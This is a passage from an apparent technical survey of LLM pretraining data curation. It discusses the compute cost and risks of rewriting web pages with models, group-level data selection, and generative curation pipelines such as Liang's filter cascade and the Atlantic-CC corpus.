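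Part of the 12-point gain on MMLU may come from Llama's own knowledge instead of knowledge recovered from the web. Su and colleagues' prompts restrict the model to what the page contains, whereas Nguyen and colleagues deliberately draw on Llama's knowledge. When a 70-billion-parameter model improves a thin page about kidneys, for example, it can add facts that the page never had.

Rewriting at this scale also takes far more compute than filtering. Suppose that each rewritten page is as long as its original, and ignore the prompt and the reasoning. Llama then processes 690 billion tokens for a pool of 345 billion, which takes

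2 × (70 × 10⁹) × (690 × 10⁹) ≈ 9.7 × 10²² operations.

That is about 17 times the compute of the 7-billion-parameter training run.

Smaller rewriters need less compute. Datology AI, a data-curation company, found diminishing returns from rewriters above about 3 billion parameters, according to *It's All Training* (2026). *RePro* (2025) fine-tunes a 4-billion-parameter model to preserve a page's meaning when rewriting it. Models trained on its filtered rewrites were better than models trained on filtered original text, whereas Nguyen and colleagues found the opposite with Llama. Datology AI and *RePro* both got their best results from mixing rewritten and original text.

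### What can go wrong

The most direct risk of rewriting is that the model will write something false in fluent prose, such as an instruction to leave vinegar in a kettle for a day. A quality classifier cannot detect the error, and the original page may no longer be in the corpus. Su and colleagues did not check their 1.9 trillion rewritten tokens for accuracy or faithfulness. They suggested that misinformation might explain why some scores fell after they rewrote low-quality pages.

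Rewritten text is also more uniform than web text. Jiao and Xiong (2026), in *Effective Synthetic Data Curation Requires Group-Level Signals*, compared 1,000 web samples from DCLM with 1,000 rewritten samples from RePro. The rewritten samples varied less in token choice, information density and estimated effect on a model. Training on a lot of such text can narrow the range of what a model writes, a problem known as model collapse.

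A classifier that scores one page at a time cannot detect this, so Jiao and Xiong measured the value of whole groups of pages. They built groups that had the same average page score but covered between 1 and 20 subjects, trained a 400-million-parameter model further on each group, and recorded the change in its loss. The changes differed widely between groups.

Selecting the best groups of 5,120 pages in this way improved scores on tasks that require writing an answer by 16.9% relative to the starting model, compared with 6.3% for selecting by individual scores and 4.7% for random selection. On multiple-choice tests, all three methods gained about the same amount, so the benchmarks that most filtering studies use could hide the problem. However, the evidence is thin, because much of the advantage came from SQuAD, where the score rose from 7.5 to 16.2, and that advantage disappeared in a repeat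 with groups of 10,240 pages.

Jiao and Xiong then tested heavier rewriting with 1, 10 or 50 versions of each source page, keeping the total at 716,800 sequences. At 50 versions, the whole set came from only 14,336 original pages. Methods that account for how pages relate to one another improved on the starting model, while those that score each page separately, including FineWeb-Edu's classifier, did not. Ten versions per page is within current practice, since some of the knowledge texts for the Chinese model Kimi K2 were rephrased up to ten times.

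*It's All Training* uses no crawled pages as training text. Its corpus, SYNTH, contains almost 80 billion tokens that language models generated from 58,698 Wikipedia articles. A 600-million-parameter model trained on it came within 4.7 points of the similar-sized Qwen3-0.6B on multiple-choice tests, with far fewer training tokens. But it was well behind Qwen3-0.6B on tests such as ARC that reward broad knowledge of the web, which the paper attributes to the limited set of source articles.

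### Generative Curation

The methods above all start from text that a program has already extracted from HTML. Conventional extractors tend to flatten tables, strip indentation from code and damage formulas. Some groups have since replaced them with language models. *AICC* (2025) uses a 600-million-parameter model to label which parts of a page's HTML are content, and builds a corpus of 7.3 trillion tokens this way. *ReScraper* (2026) trains one model of the same size to do both the extraction and the cleaning that hand-written rules used to do. Models of 2.8 billion parameters trained on its output scored 3.8% higher, in relative terms, than those trained on the strongest alternative.

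*Generative Curation Yields Bigger and Better Data for Pretraining LLMs* (Liang, December 2026) merged extraction and filtering into one step. A large language model receives a page's raw HTML and a written specification of useful training data, then either turns the page into training text or rejects it. A developer edits the specification to change what the corpus contains.

From the same pool of Common Crawl pages, this method produced 13.5 times as many tokens as DCLM's pipeline and 1.3 times as many as Nemotron-CC's, which implies that Nemotron-CC's pipeline produced about ten times as many as DCLM's. The published Nemotron-CC and DCLM corpora differ by a factor of only 4.4 in distinct original text, so these ratios depend heavily on the pool and on how one counts copies and rewritten text.

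Liang trained models of 157 million, 1 billion and 2.9 billion parameters on the results and measured their loss on two collections of test text. Generative Curation gave fewer bits per byte than both baselines, by up to 12.9%. For a model at 0.9 bits per byte and four bytes per token, a 12.9% reduction would lower perplexity from about 12 to about 9. That is a large gain, but it does not imply a higher MMLU score than DCLM's, because strict filters can raise exam scores while raising the loss on ordinary text.

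Running a large model on the HTML of every page in a crawl takes too much compute, so Liang trained a cascade of three small models to copy its decisions: a fastText classifier, a transformer with 26 million parameters and a BERT model with 68 million. The models run from fastest to slowest, and each passes on only the pages it cannot rule out. If fastText rejects 600 of 1,000 pages and the small transformer rejects another 150, BERT reads only 250, and the cascade uses about 40% of the compute needed to run BERT on all 1,000.

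The cascade agreed with the large model on 94.6% of the decisions to keep or reject a page. Whether that is good depends on how many pages the large model keeps. If it keeps 300 of 1,000, a filter that rejects everything would agree with it 70% of the time. The cascade would disagree with it on 54 pages. If those errors split evenly between pages wrongly kept and pages wrongly rejected, the cascade would also keep 300 pages, including 27 that the large model would have rejected.

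At 1 billion and 2.9 billion parameters, models trained on the cascade's output reached a best loss 5.3% to 9.1% lower than models trained on the large model's own output. This is surprising because the cascade copies the large model. One possible reason is that a fast filter can process more of the crawl, so the models repeat less text during training.

Liang used the cascade to build Atlantic-CC, a corpus of 17.1 trillion tokens, and released the code and models needed to reproduce it. Atlantic-CC is 2.7 times the size of Nemotron-CC. A frontier training run of 41 trillion tokens would go through it about 2.4 times, compared with 11 times for DCLM-Baseline.
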